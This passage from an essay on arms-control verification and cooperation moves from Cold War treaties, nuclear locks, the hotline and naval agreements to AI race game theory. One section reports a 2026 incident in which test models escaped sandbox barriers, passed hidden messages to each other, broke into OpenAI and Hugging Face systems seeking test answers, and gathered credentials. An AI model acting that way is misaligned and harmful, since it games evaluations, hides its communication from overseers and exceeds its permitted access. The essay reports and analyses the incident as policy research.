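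The strongest evidence comes from negotiations in which the inspections changed. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on trucks and could be hidden from satellites. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories. The hardest problem was a Soviet plant that made both a banned missile, the SS-20, and a permitted one, the SS-25. Engineers devised an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's details. Soviet political leaders also decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987 and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.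 The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it.

The INF talks fit the theory well, but Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power between the failed round and the successful one. He wanted to spend less on weapons, and might have accepted inspections that his predecessors would have refused even if they had thought them just as harmless. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the trade-off important, but it doesn't mean that the trade-off caused all of that spending.

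### When a weapon resembles something harmless

Vaynman and Volpe start from the same trade-off and ask which technologies make it worse. The first of their two measures is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on how the military and civilian versions look, whether they share manufacturing methods, where people keep and operate them, and how quickly a civilian version could become a weapon. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks much like one that enriches it for bombs.

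The second measure is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on how many different jobs the technology does and how little it costs to adapt it to another. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they see more that is unrelated to the agreement when integration is high. Combining the two measures gives four situations.

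| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, often without inspections. Long-range missiles after 1970; satellites before 1970. | Agreement possible if inspections are limited or unnecessary. Warships, aircraft, tanks, artillery. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible if governments accept close inspections. Nuclear material, chemical weapons. | A "dead zone" in which agreements rarely work. Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites after 1970. |

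Inspections can work even when it is hard to tell from outside how a technology is being used, as with nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets governments run nuclear power stations if international inspectors can check that they aren't diverting fuel to bombs. West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but only on nuclear technology, since an inspector learns little about tanks or aircraft from visiting a reactor. Inspections also helped West Germany convince Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

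To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapons platform since the industrial revolution. They identified 24 from existing lists and the texts of arms agreements from 1816 to 2010. They split the technologies that changed greatly over time into periods, which gave 29 episodes. They then rated each episode as high or low on both measures and compared the ratings with the history of negotiations. Two episodes fell into the best group, five into the dead zone, six into the group that needs close inspections and 16 into the group of recognisable but widely used weapons.

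They left out weapon components and tools for making weapons, such as semiconductors and engines. Governments have never agreed to limit most of these, so including them would have added many easy confirmations to the dead zone. Leaving them out was fair and made the test harder for their theory to pass.

The test still has weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe made the ratings themselves, partly from records of the same negotiations they were trying to explain. They concede that technology's effect is hard to separate from other influences in several episodes, such as limits that victors imposed on a defeated country. The theory can also be hard to refute. In the dead zone, they count both the absence of an agreement and the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed without inspections, as support. The best group has only two episodes, so much depends on how well they explain missiles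 and satellites.

### Missiles became easier to recognise and satellites harder

At first, missiles and space launchers were almost the same machines. The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 was a modified long-range missile, and American astronauts rode converted Atlas missiles. A 1962 American intelligence estimate reported that Soviet space and military programmes used "the same boosters and launching facilities". Satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites, but a photograph of a launch pad did not show whether the next rocket would carry a scientific instrument or a warhead, so the 1964 proposal had to include space factories.

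Missiles and space launchers then became less alike. A missile has to survive an attack and launch at a few minutes' notice, so both militaries moved theirs into hardened silos scattered over remote areas, and the Soviet Union later put some on trucks. Space launchers grew larger to lift heavier loads, and still stood in the open at well-known sites for days while crews fuelled them and waited for good weather. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell Soviet missiles from space rockets. In the SALT talks Washington stopped asking for inspections, and neither side needed to visit the other's space centres.

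Coe and Vaynman give more credit to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the rockets had changed independently of the satellite cameras. Both changes probably mattered, because cameras could count silos only after silos had been built. The negotiators also made counting easier by limiting launchers, which stay in place, rather than missiles.

Limits on space weapons, by contrast, became harder to verify. In the early 1960s each satellite had one job, which its orbit and radio transmissions often revealed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections of satellites, because American officials were confident they could detect such weapons. During the 1970s spacecraft learned to manoeuvre, meet and dock, and a vehicle that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach one to destroy it. Armies and companies came to rely on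 satellites for navigation, communications and mapping, so inspecting them would have revealed far more than before.

Washington and Moscow discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, and twice more in the 1980s. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as such a weapon, because it could meet and seize a satellite. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove it wasn't one. They also suspected that Soviet spacecraft might hide weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, because many systems built for other purposes could attack satellites, and that inspections would expose too much. None of the talks produced an agreement.

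### Politics, parity and fear

Historians usually explain the missile treaties by fear and parity, with little reference to the shape of rockets. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and by the early 1970s their arsenals were roughly equal. Vaynman and Volpe accept that both factors made agreements more attractive, but argue that neither explains why verification was a much bigger obstacle in the 1960s than in the 1970s.

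The reply works well against fear as an explanation, because the freeze failed in 1964, only 15 months after the crisis, when memories of it were fresher than in 1972. Parity is harder to dismiss. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have made the gap permanent. Vaynman and Volpe themselves report that Moscow wanted to avoid limits because it expected to catch up soon. Moscow would have had good reason to refuse even if its missiles had looked nothing like its space rockets.

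Their best evidence is that in June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union, under the same leaders, signed SALT II on missiles while making no progress on anti-satellite weapons. General goodwill can't explain this difference. But the two sides were also unequal in anti-satellite weapons, since the Soviet Union had already tested one that worked while the American system was still in development. In the 1980s Reagan also wanted a missile defence in space, which a strict ban would have obstructed. Technology made these agreements harder to write, but Washington also had other reasons to move slowly on them.

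Coe and Vaynman face a related objection, that domestic politics blocks arms control. They answer that hawks and doves disagree over verification only because strict inspections are dangerous. If inspections were harmless, doves could accept whatever the most suspicious senator demanded. The test ban fits this argument poorly. The American military chiefs doubted that inspections would catch underground tests, but they also wanted to keep testing to stay ahead. Even perfect inspections would have answered only the first concern.

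People who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also use doubts about verification to oppose it. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of verification, gives the example of setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavern to muffle the tremor. The method was real but would have been hard to carry out in secret. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed ideal conditions for it, while supporters stressed how easily it could go wrong. In March 1963, the Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* suggested that better seismology had already made American insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

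Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives politics a larger role. According to the New Books Network summary, it argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by unrest can make arms control possible. That fits the case of the INF Treaty, where a new Soviet leader and a new kind of scanner arrived within a few years of each other. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters when other things are equal, and other things were not equal in the missile case. The number of inspections in 1963, the space factories in 1964 and the Shuttle in 1978 were real obstacles, but removing them would have helped only governments that already wanted to stop.

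## Nuclear locks and crisis lines shared between rivals

A government that wants more nuclear weapons can still want none of them to go off without its leaders' orders. From the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union helped each other a little to keep control of their weapons and agreed to warn each other about accidents, while both kept building more.

### Locks on American weapons in Europe

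By 1960 the United States had nuclear weapons all over Western Europe, some of them on aircraft and missiles operated by allied crews. American soldiers were supposed to control the warheads. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured the bases that December with members of Congress. He later recalled finding allied planes loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single young American with a rifle. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, were already working on a lock to prevent unauthorized use of the weapons.

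A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon or on its casing. It blocks the arming signals until someone enters a code held by senior commanders. The earliest versions were simple combination locks. Later ones had longer codes and disabled the weapon after several wrong attempts. The locks protect against a thief or a rogue officer, but not against a fire or plane crash that sets off the weapon's explosives. Designers dealt with those dangers separately, for example by using explosives that are hard to set off by accident.

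In June 1962, President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* committed the US government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them.

### What Washington told Moscow

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders would probably hit Americans or their allies. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the devices at an arms control conference in Michigan, in a speech that Soviet officials were likely to notice. American and Soviet scientists also discussed the locks privately.

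The Americans told the Soviets the principle behind the locks and that they were using them. No public record shows that they handed over hardware, circuit diagrams or codes. The Soviet Union later fitted locks of its own design. It is hard to know how much the American hints contributed, because Soviet leaders kept a close watch on their officers and had good reason to want locks anyway.

The basic idea of locking a nuclear weapon was safe to share because it had little to do with how a bomb works. The more advanced locks are riskier to share. Designers put them deep inside the warhead so that a thief cannot bypass them without wrecking the weapon. Teaching someone to build one therefore means explaining the circuits around it, and a rival who understood the American version might also learn how to defeat it.

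### Simple and complex safety technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, built a theory on this difference in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Governments sometimes refuse to help rivals avoid nuclear accidents, even though they seem to have every reason to help. The usual explanations are political, such as hostility or fear of seeming to approve of the other side's arsenal, but Ding argues that the technology matters as well. A general description is enough to pass on a simple safety device. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his finding that complex devices require specialists on both sides to work together closely, with a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

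His cases include American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The Soviet case of the 1960s was simple, but in the 1990s American and Russian specialists worked on harder problems, such as how to protect warheads in transport and storage. The directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories began exchanging visits in 1992, before their governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in 1994. Scientists who had got to know each other could judge what was safe to discuss.

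American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in the 1990s, when Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn. The programme collapsed at the end of the decade, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The United States never shared its lock technology with China.

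Hostility alone can't explain this pattern. The United States was on worse terms with Moscow in 1962 than with Beijing in the mid-1990s, but it volunteered information to Moscow. By the 1990s anyone could read about the principle of the locks, so China could gain only from the sensitive details. This fits Ding's theory, but there are few cases, and politics changed along with the technology. Russia in the 1990s was poor and fairly friendly, and Washington feared that Russian weapons might be stolen, so American officials had unusually strong reasons to help.

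### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, had proposed a direct line between the two governments in 1958, but negotiations stalled until the crisis made the need obvious. The United States formally proposed the line in December 1962, and they signed a memorandum to set it up on 20 June 1963. The Stanley Center (2020), an American policy institute, calls it the first exception to the Cold War stalemate in arms control.

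The memorandum required each government to run the equipment on its own territory. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the main telegraph cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. The two governments chose written messages over a telephone because a conversation would have depended on rapid translation, and a leader could read a text carefully before answering. They encoded the messages with commercial machines and tapes of random characters, so neither had to reveal its own ciphers.

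Neither government has published a full list of when it used the line. The Arms Control Association says the United States first used it when Kennedy was assassinated, but the State Department's Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes a Soviet message of 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, as the first substantive one. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts 11 known episodes during the Cold War and examines the 1967 exchange closely. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days.

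Some of these messages served the line's purpose. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in the Mediterranean. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline, and Kosygin informed Egypt. Johnson had also complained that the Soviet press was accusing American planes of joining the war. Moscow checked with Soviet ships in the area, which reported that the accusation was untrue, and it disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson what they had found.

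On 10 June Kosygin used the hotline to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson did not threaten him in return, and the fighting ended that day. Simon and Simon credit the calm American response more than the hotline, which they consider a poor channel for negotiation. They add that messages sent this fast can arrive before governments have learned, through slower contacts, what the other side means. A hotline carries threats as quickly as reassurances, but it does let each leader know exactly what the other has said.

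Richard Nixon used the line in 1971 and 1973, and Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

### The 1971 agreement on accidents

The next agreement came out of the talks that led to the 1972 missile limits. Two working groups, on accidents and the hotline, finished well before the main negotiators. Both governments signed the agreement on 30 September 1971, and the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives the text.

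The agreement required each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war, and to try to make the weapon harmless. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, if this could create a risk of war. Each had to announce in advance any missile launch that would travel beyond its own territory towards the other. They were to use the hotline for urgent messages. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to improve them "as it deems necessary", so neither could demand to see the other's.

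Little is publicly known about how often either side gave notice of an accident. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed them data from an exercise. After the press reported the false alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous, which offended American officials. The treaty required a warning only if the event could create a risk of war, and it largely left that judgment to the side with the problem. A government that had just discovered its own mistake could easily decide that the risk had passed.

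Launch notices became more routine in 1988, when the two countries opened special centres to exchange them and agreed to announce all tests of their long-range ballistic missiles. In *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), Alberque, Pomper and colleagues judge these agreements durable and successful, although New START has expired.

### Rules for warships

American and Soviet ships spent much of the 1960s harassing each other. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew, after making close passes over the aircraft carrier USS Essex. Washington proposed talks that year, and Moscow agreed in 1970. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, writes that naval staffs settled the terms in two nine-day sessions because they kept the discussion practical and out of politics.

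The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when spying on its ships. It banned simulated attacks and required pilots to be cautious near ships launching aircraft. It set no minimum distances, which would have been easy to argue about, and no limit on the number or position of ships. The two navies met every year to review complaints.

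Harassment at sea resembles the weapons game on a small scale, since a captain who cuts across a rival's path can disrupt an exercise and lose little by it. But the victims see every breach, so neither side needed inspectors, and the annual meeting gave both a regular chance to respond. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, cites a second-hand figure that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. He also says that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident.

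The meetings survived worse relations than those of 1972. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how in April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of several breaches around one landing ship in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing that year's meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer pointed out that the meeting was the place to seek redress, so the delegation went, but it declined the lavish entertainment. The Soviet officers kept reminding their guests that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1983 the American navy secretary said that when his side raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped".

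The agreement worked less well where the two sides disagreed about the law. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow considered its own. The Americans claimed a right to pass through, and rules about safe distances could not settle that dispute.

### Whether safer weapons are easier to use

Locks and crisis lines might also make nuclear weapons more acceptable. Kennedy's order covered weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed", and the locks helped him answer worries in Congress while the deployment grew. About 7,000 American warheads were in Europe by the early 1970s. A leader who trusts the locks may feel freer to put forces on alert in a crisis. Schelling argued that nuclear threats work partly because a crisis might get out of hand, and on that view reducing the danger also makes leaders somewhat less cautious. Helping a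 newer nuclear state secure its weapons may also look like approval of its arsenal.

Part of this objection can be tested with a simple calculation. If a lock cuts the yearly chance that someone will set off a particular weapon without permission by 90 percent, a government would need ten times as many weapons to bring the total risk back to its old level. The American stockpile in Europe grew far less than that after 1962, so unless the locks were much less effective, they reduced the risk of unauthorised use. The calculation doesn't cover deliberate war, and nobody can measure how much bolder the locks made leaders.

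The main reply is that an accident on one side would have endangered both. In January 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland, and the bombs' ordinary explosives detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the base had a radar that watched for Soviet missiles, so a nuclear explosion there could have cut off the radar and looked like the start of an attack. The features that prevented a nuclear explosion therefore protected the Soviet Union as well as the United States. Refusing to help a rival with safety in order to make it cautious would have been dangerous.

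### Cooperation while arsenals grew

The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. The safety measures could continue through this build-up because abandoning them brought so little advantage. Each government wanted to control its own weapons whatever its rival did. A side that left its weapons unlocked would be a little readier to fire, but would run most of the risk itself. Some American forces may have done this. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote that for years the Air Force had set the unlocking codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force denied. Moscow would have had reason to worry if it had known, but no reason to remove its own locks.

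The hotline was the kind of common standard that Barrett says more or less enforces itself, because one end is useless without the other. The agreements also called for specific information, such as a launch time or a ship's position, which each side could give without revealing the inside of a warhead. Both Washington and Moscow had large nuclear forces and ocean-going navies, so each had something to lose from a collision or a false alarm.

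Pedrozo, who opposed a similar naval agreement with China in 2012, thought several of these conditions were missing. China's navy was much weaker than the American one, and he thought an agreement would give it prestige while the United States got little in return. Chinese fishing boats and law-enforcement ships did most of the harassing, and a deal between navies would not bind them. The two governments also disagreed about what a foreign military ship may do off China's coast. China has since built a much larger navy, which weakens his first point but not the other two.

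Cooperation that depends on regular work between specialists has been more fragile. In 2016 China and the United States opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed the official work. In July 2026 experts from the two countries met at the centre for an unofficial dialogue.

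## Loss of control of AI as a common danger

American officials told Moscow about nuclear locks because they wanted to protect Americans. In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton argued that governments had a similar reason to help each other control AI. Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

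At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that each country do its own research on making AI benevolent and share the results with everyone. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports that he compared developing AI to raising a tiger cub, which is safe only if the owner can train it not to kill. Hinton doesn't expect governments to cooperate on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, because they want to use these against each other. But no government wants AI to take over from people, so he thinks a country that learned how to prevent this "would be very happy to share it with other countries". In December, GZERO Media (2025) reported his suggestion that researchers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that a system much cleverer than people would still care for them, though nobody yet knows how to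 do this.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, write that the United States and China share two dangers. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could escape human control, and a rogue group could use AI to invent a new disease. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence either.

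In September 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said at the White House that AI development should be "always under human control". That morning President Donald Trump had written that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Neither remark was a commitment. A shared wish to avoid a danger also doesn't guarantee restraint, since the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid nuclear war and still built tens of thousands of warheads.

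### A danger from the rivals' own laboratories

Polio would have paralysed children even if there had been no Cold War, but an AI system that escaped control would probably come from one of the American or Chinese laboratories competing to build the most powerful AI. A small example of this occurred in the summer of 2026.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 recorded events and said the company did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion.

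OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards but tried to keep them off the internet. The models got round the barriers, left messages for each other in places where they were not supposed to communicate, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. They were mainly looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks mentioned in the messages were among those 198. One model described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, but the attack continued.

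OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It was only a partial loss of control, since the company stopped the tests and isolated the main model once it understood what was happening. But that took a long time. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed models reaching the internet. The people who dealt with the resulting problems in early July did not realize how much the models were communicating, and after they rebuilt the affected system, the models got back onto the internet the same day. The models were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI did not report any attempt to gain power over people. But it found that some had started collecting passwords and access for the group's general use, which went beyond their own tasks.

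OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the story was told. But Hugging Face's own records support the main claim, that an AI system carried out the attack, and OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the models had behaved.

The danger of losing control of AI is a by-product of building a contested technology, much like the fallout from nuclear tests. AI developers would need an equivalent of underground testing, a way to remove that danger while keeping the technology's power.

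The incident also showed how easily an accident could be mistaken for an attack. For five days nobody outside OpenAI could say whose models had broken into Hugging Face. If Chinese officials had found the same models in a ministry's network, they would have had good reason to suspect the American government. If a system had escaped for good and was copying itself between countries, it would have been something like Yang's pathogen, since both governments would want to stop it and neither would lose strength by helping. Before it escaped, though, it would have been one side's most valuable asset.

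### Terrorists with AI

Terrorist misuse of AI is closer to a disease from the start, because neither government wants terrorists to be able to cause an epidemic and both countries would suffer from one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A company can refuse to help a stranger design a virus without weakening its country's armed forces. A ban that also covers governments would be as hard to enforce as the Biological Weapons Convention.

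Preventing misuse is a weakest-link good in Barrett's sense, because a terrorist needs only one capable model without effective safeguards. Hugging Face's investigators found that safeguards were uneven when they tried to analyse the attack. Leading commercial models blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the investigators used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Such models are useful to defenders, but nobody can stop terrorists from using them too. Restricting them would also make it harder for Beijing to offer open models to developing countries as an alternative to dependence on a few American companies.

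### How afraid each side is

Hinton's argument holds only if governments fear losing control of AI, and how much they fear it affects what they will do. Adding this danger to the weapons game, with numbers invented for illustration, makes that effect precise.

Suppose each side that builds creates some chance of a catastrophe that would hurt both sides equally. Let *d* be the expected loss from one builder, meaning the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss. One builder costs each side *d*, and two builders cost each side 2*d*. (This slightly overstates the danger from two builders, since the catastrophe can happen only once.)

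| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −*d*, 5 − *d* |
| A builds | 5 − *d*, −*d* | 1 − 2*d*, 1 − 2*d* |

If B restrains, A does better by building when 5 − *d* > 3, which means *d* is below 2. If B builds, A does better by building when 1 − 2*d* > −*d*, which means *d* is below 1. So if *d* is below 1, each side builds regardless of what the other does, as in the original game. If *d* is between 1 and 2, each side wants to build only if the other restrains. If *d* is above 2, both restrain without any agreement.

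Suppose the catastrophe would reduce each side's payoff by 20, four times what a side gets from building alone when there is no danger. The table gives A's payoffs for three estimates of the chance that one builder causes the catastrophe.

| Chance per builder | *d* | A's payoffs if B restrains | A's payoffs if B builds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6 | Restrain 3, build 4.4 | Restrain −0.6, build −0.2 | Both build |
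| 7.5% | 1.5 | Restrain 3, build 3.5 | Restrain −1.5, build −2 | One builds, if each guesses the other's choice correctly |
| 15% | 3 | Restrain 3, build 2 | Restrain −3, build −5 | Both restrain |

At 3 percent, both sides still build, although each ends up with −0.2 instead of the 1 it got when building was safe. The danger does make an agreement easier to enforce. The chance of catching a cheat multiplied by the penalty must now exceed 2 − *d*, or 1.4, instead of 2. With a penalty of 4, inspectors need to catch more than 35 percent of cheating instead of more than 50 percent.

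The 7.5 percent case resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Building is the better choice for a side that thinks the other will probably not build. If both think so, both build and get the worst result. A side can also try to win by committing itself early and visibly, which is a reason to announce large AI projects.

Each government acts on its own estimate of the chance of losing control, and the two estimates may differ. Suppose A puts the chance at 3 percent and B puts it at 15 percent. A builds regardless of what B does, and B holds back regardless of what A does, so A alone gets the technology while B faces the danger without the benefit. With any two different estimates from the table, the less worried side builds alone. If B's estimate is correct, building alone is worth only 2 to A, which is less than A would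 have gained from mutual restraint.

A has reason to discount B's warnings about the danger, because A knows that B gains if A slows down. Public evidence that doesn't come from B should be more convincing. For example, OpenAI embarrassed itself by reporting its own models' misconduct, so Chinese officials could hardly dismiss the report as American propaganda meant to slow them down.

Experts' estimates of the danger differ widely. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. These figures cover AI as a whole, not one country's project, so they can't be used directly in the table. The size of the loss is just as uncertain. If it were 200 instead of 20, both sides would restrain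 themselves unprompted at any chance above 1 percent.

Rivalry can make a shared danger less of a reason for restraint. If each side subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, as in the earlier discussion of relative gains, building remains the better choice whatever the other does until the chance of disaster passes 30 percent, and both sides hold back on their own only above 35 percent. A government that cared only about its lead would ignore the danger, since an equal loss to both sides leaves the lead unchanged. This reasoning fits a disaster that damages both economies better than it fits extinction, because a government that wants to be ahead of its rival presumably also wants to survive.

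### The Manhattan Trap

Some advocates of an American race to superintelligence accept the danger but think losing to China would be worse. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. The game above leaves out this view, because in it the side that restrains alone gets only a little less than it would if both built.

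Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the fear of falling behind is a reason against racing. They accept the assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. On these assumptions, a rival that saw such a project nearing completion would have reason to attack it. A state could pull that far ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast, which is also when its developers would find it hardest to control. The few people in charge of the system could also overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They conclude that each side would rather nobody built superintelligence, but would build it if it thought the other was doing so.

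They call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a side that thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other is also holding back. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They argue that verification is practical because building superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see and inspectors could check without learning much about the rest of the economy. They concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread the work over many smaller sites or needed far fewer chips.

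The extended game gives the same result once falling behind is worse. Suppose a side that restrains while the other builds gets −5 instead of 0, before the danger is counted, because the winner could dictate terms to it. At a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, A still prefers to restrain if B does, getting 3 instead of 2. But if B builds, A builds too, because it gets −5 by building and −8 by restraining. This is an assurance game when the chance of catastrophe is between 10 and 30 percent, and still a prisoner's dilemma below 10 percent. So a government that is afraid of both the technology and its rival won't stop on its own, but it could gain a great deal from an agreement it trusted.

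In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would trust China enough to hold back if verification lowered the chance of China building to below 10 percent.

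The argument is weaker for governments that don't share all of these fears. If AI improves gradually, no state gets a decisive advantage, and Katzke and Futerman accept that this weakens both the case for racing and their case against it. Leaders may also be willing to concentrate power at home if they expect to hold it themselves.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which two states each choose to pause or to race. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control. The paper's formulas give an assurance game if catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, assuming that the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and the result of a race is fairly predictable. Below that range both states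 race, and above it both pause. When the success of racing is more uncertain, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so states pause more readily.

They also found a problem when one state is well ahead. By their formulas, a state with a one-in-ten chance of winning can raise that chance to about one in three by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless it thinks catastrophe is more than about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. The leader would gain much less from racing, so it may pause alone and give its rival an opening.

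Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, which would make a mutual pause easier. They cite opinion polls, the international AI safety summits that began in 2023 and the government institutes set up to test AI. Much of this evidence predates Trump's return to office in 2025, and Rendall and colleagues write that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and suspect that American talk of a race could start one.

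The danger of losing control has also been used to argue for speed. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety. This would work if the leader slowed down at the dangerous point. But a leader with a rival close behind would risk losing its lead by slowing down, and a rival far behind might attack or steal the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that researchers increasingly use AI to study AI safety. If a race doubles the pace, each generation of AI is the best available for half as long, so it does less safety research before a more dangerous one replaces it.

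### Sharing safety without sharing power

Hinton's proposal also requires that governments can share methods for making AI safe without making each other's AI more powerful. Capability spillover, in which safety research also improves what an AI system can do, makes this difficult. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give answers like the ones people preferred. This makes harmful answers less common, but it also makes the model much better at doing what users ask, so companies would use the method even if they didn't care about safety.

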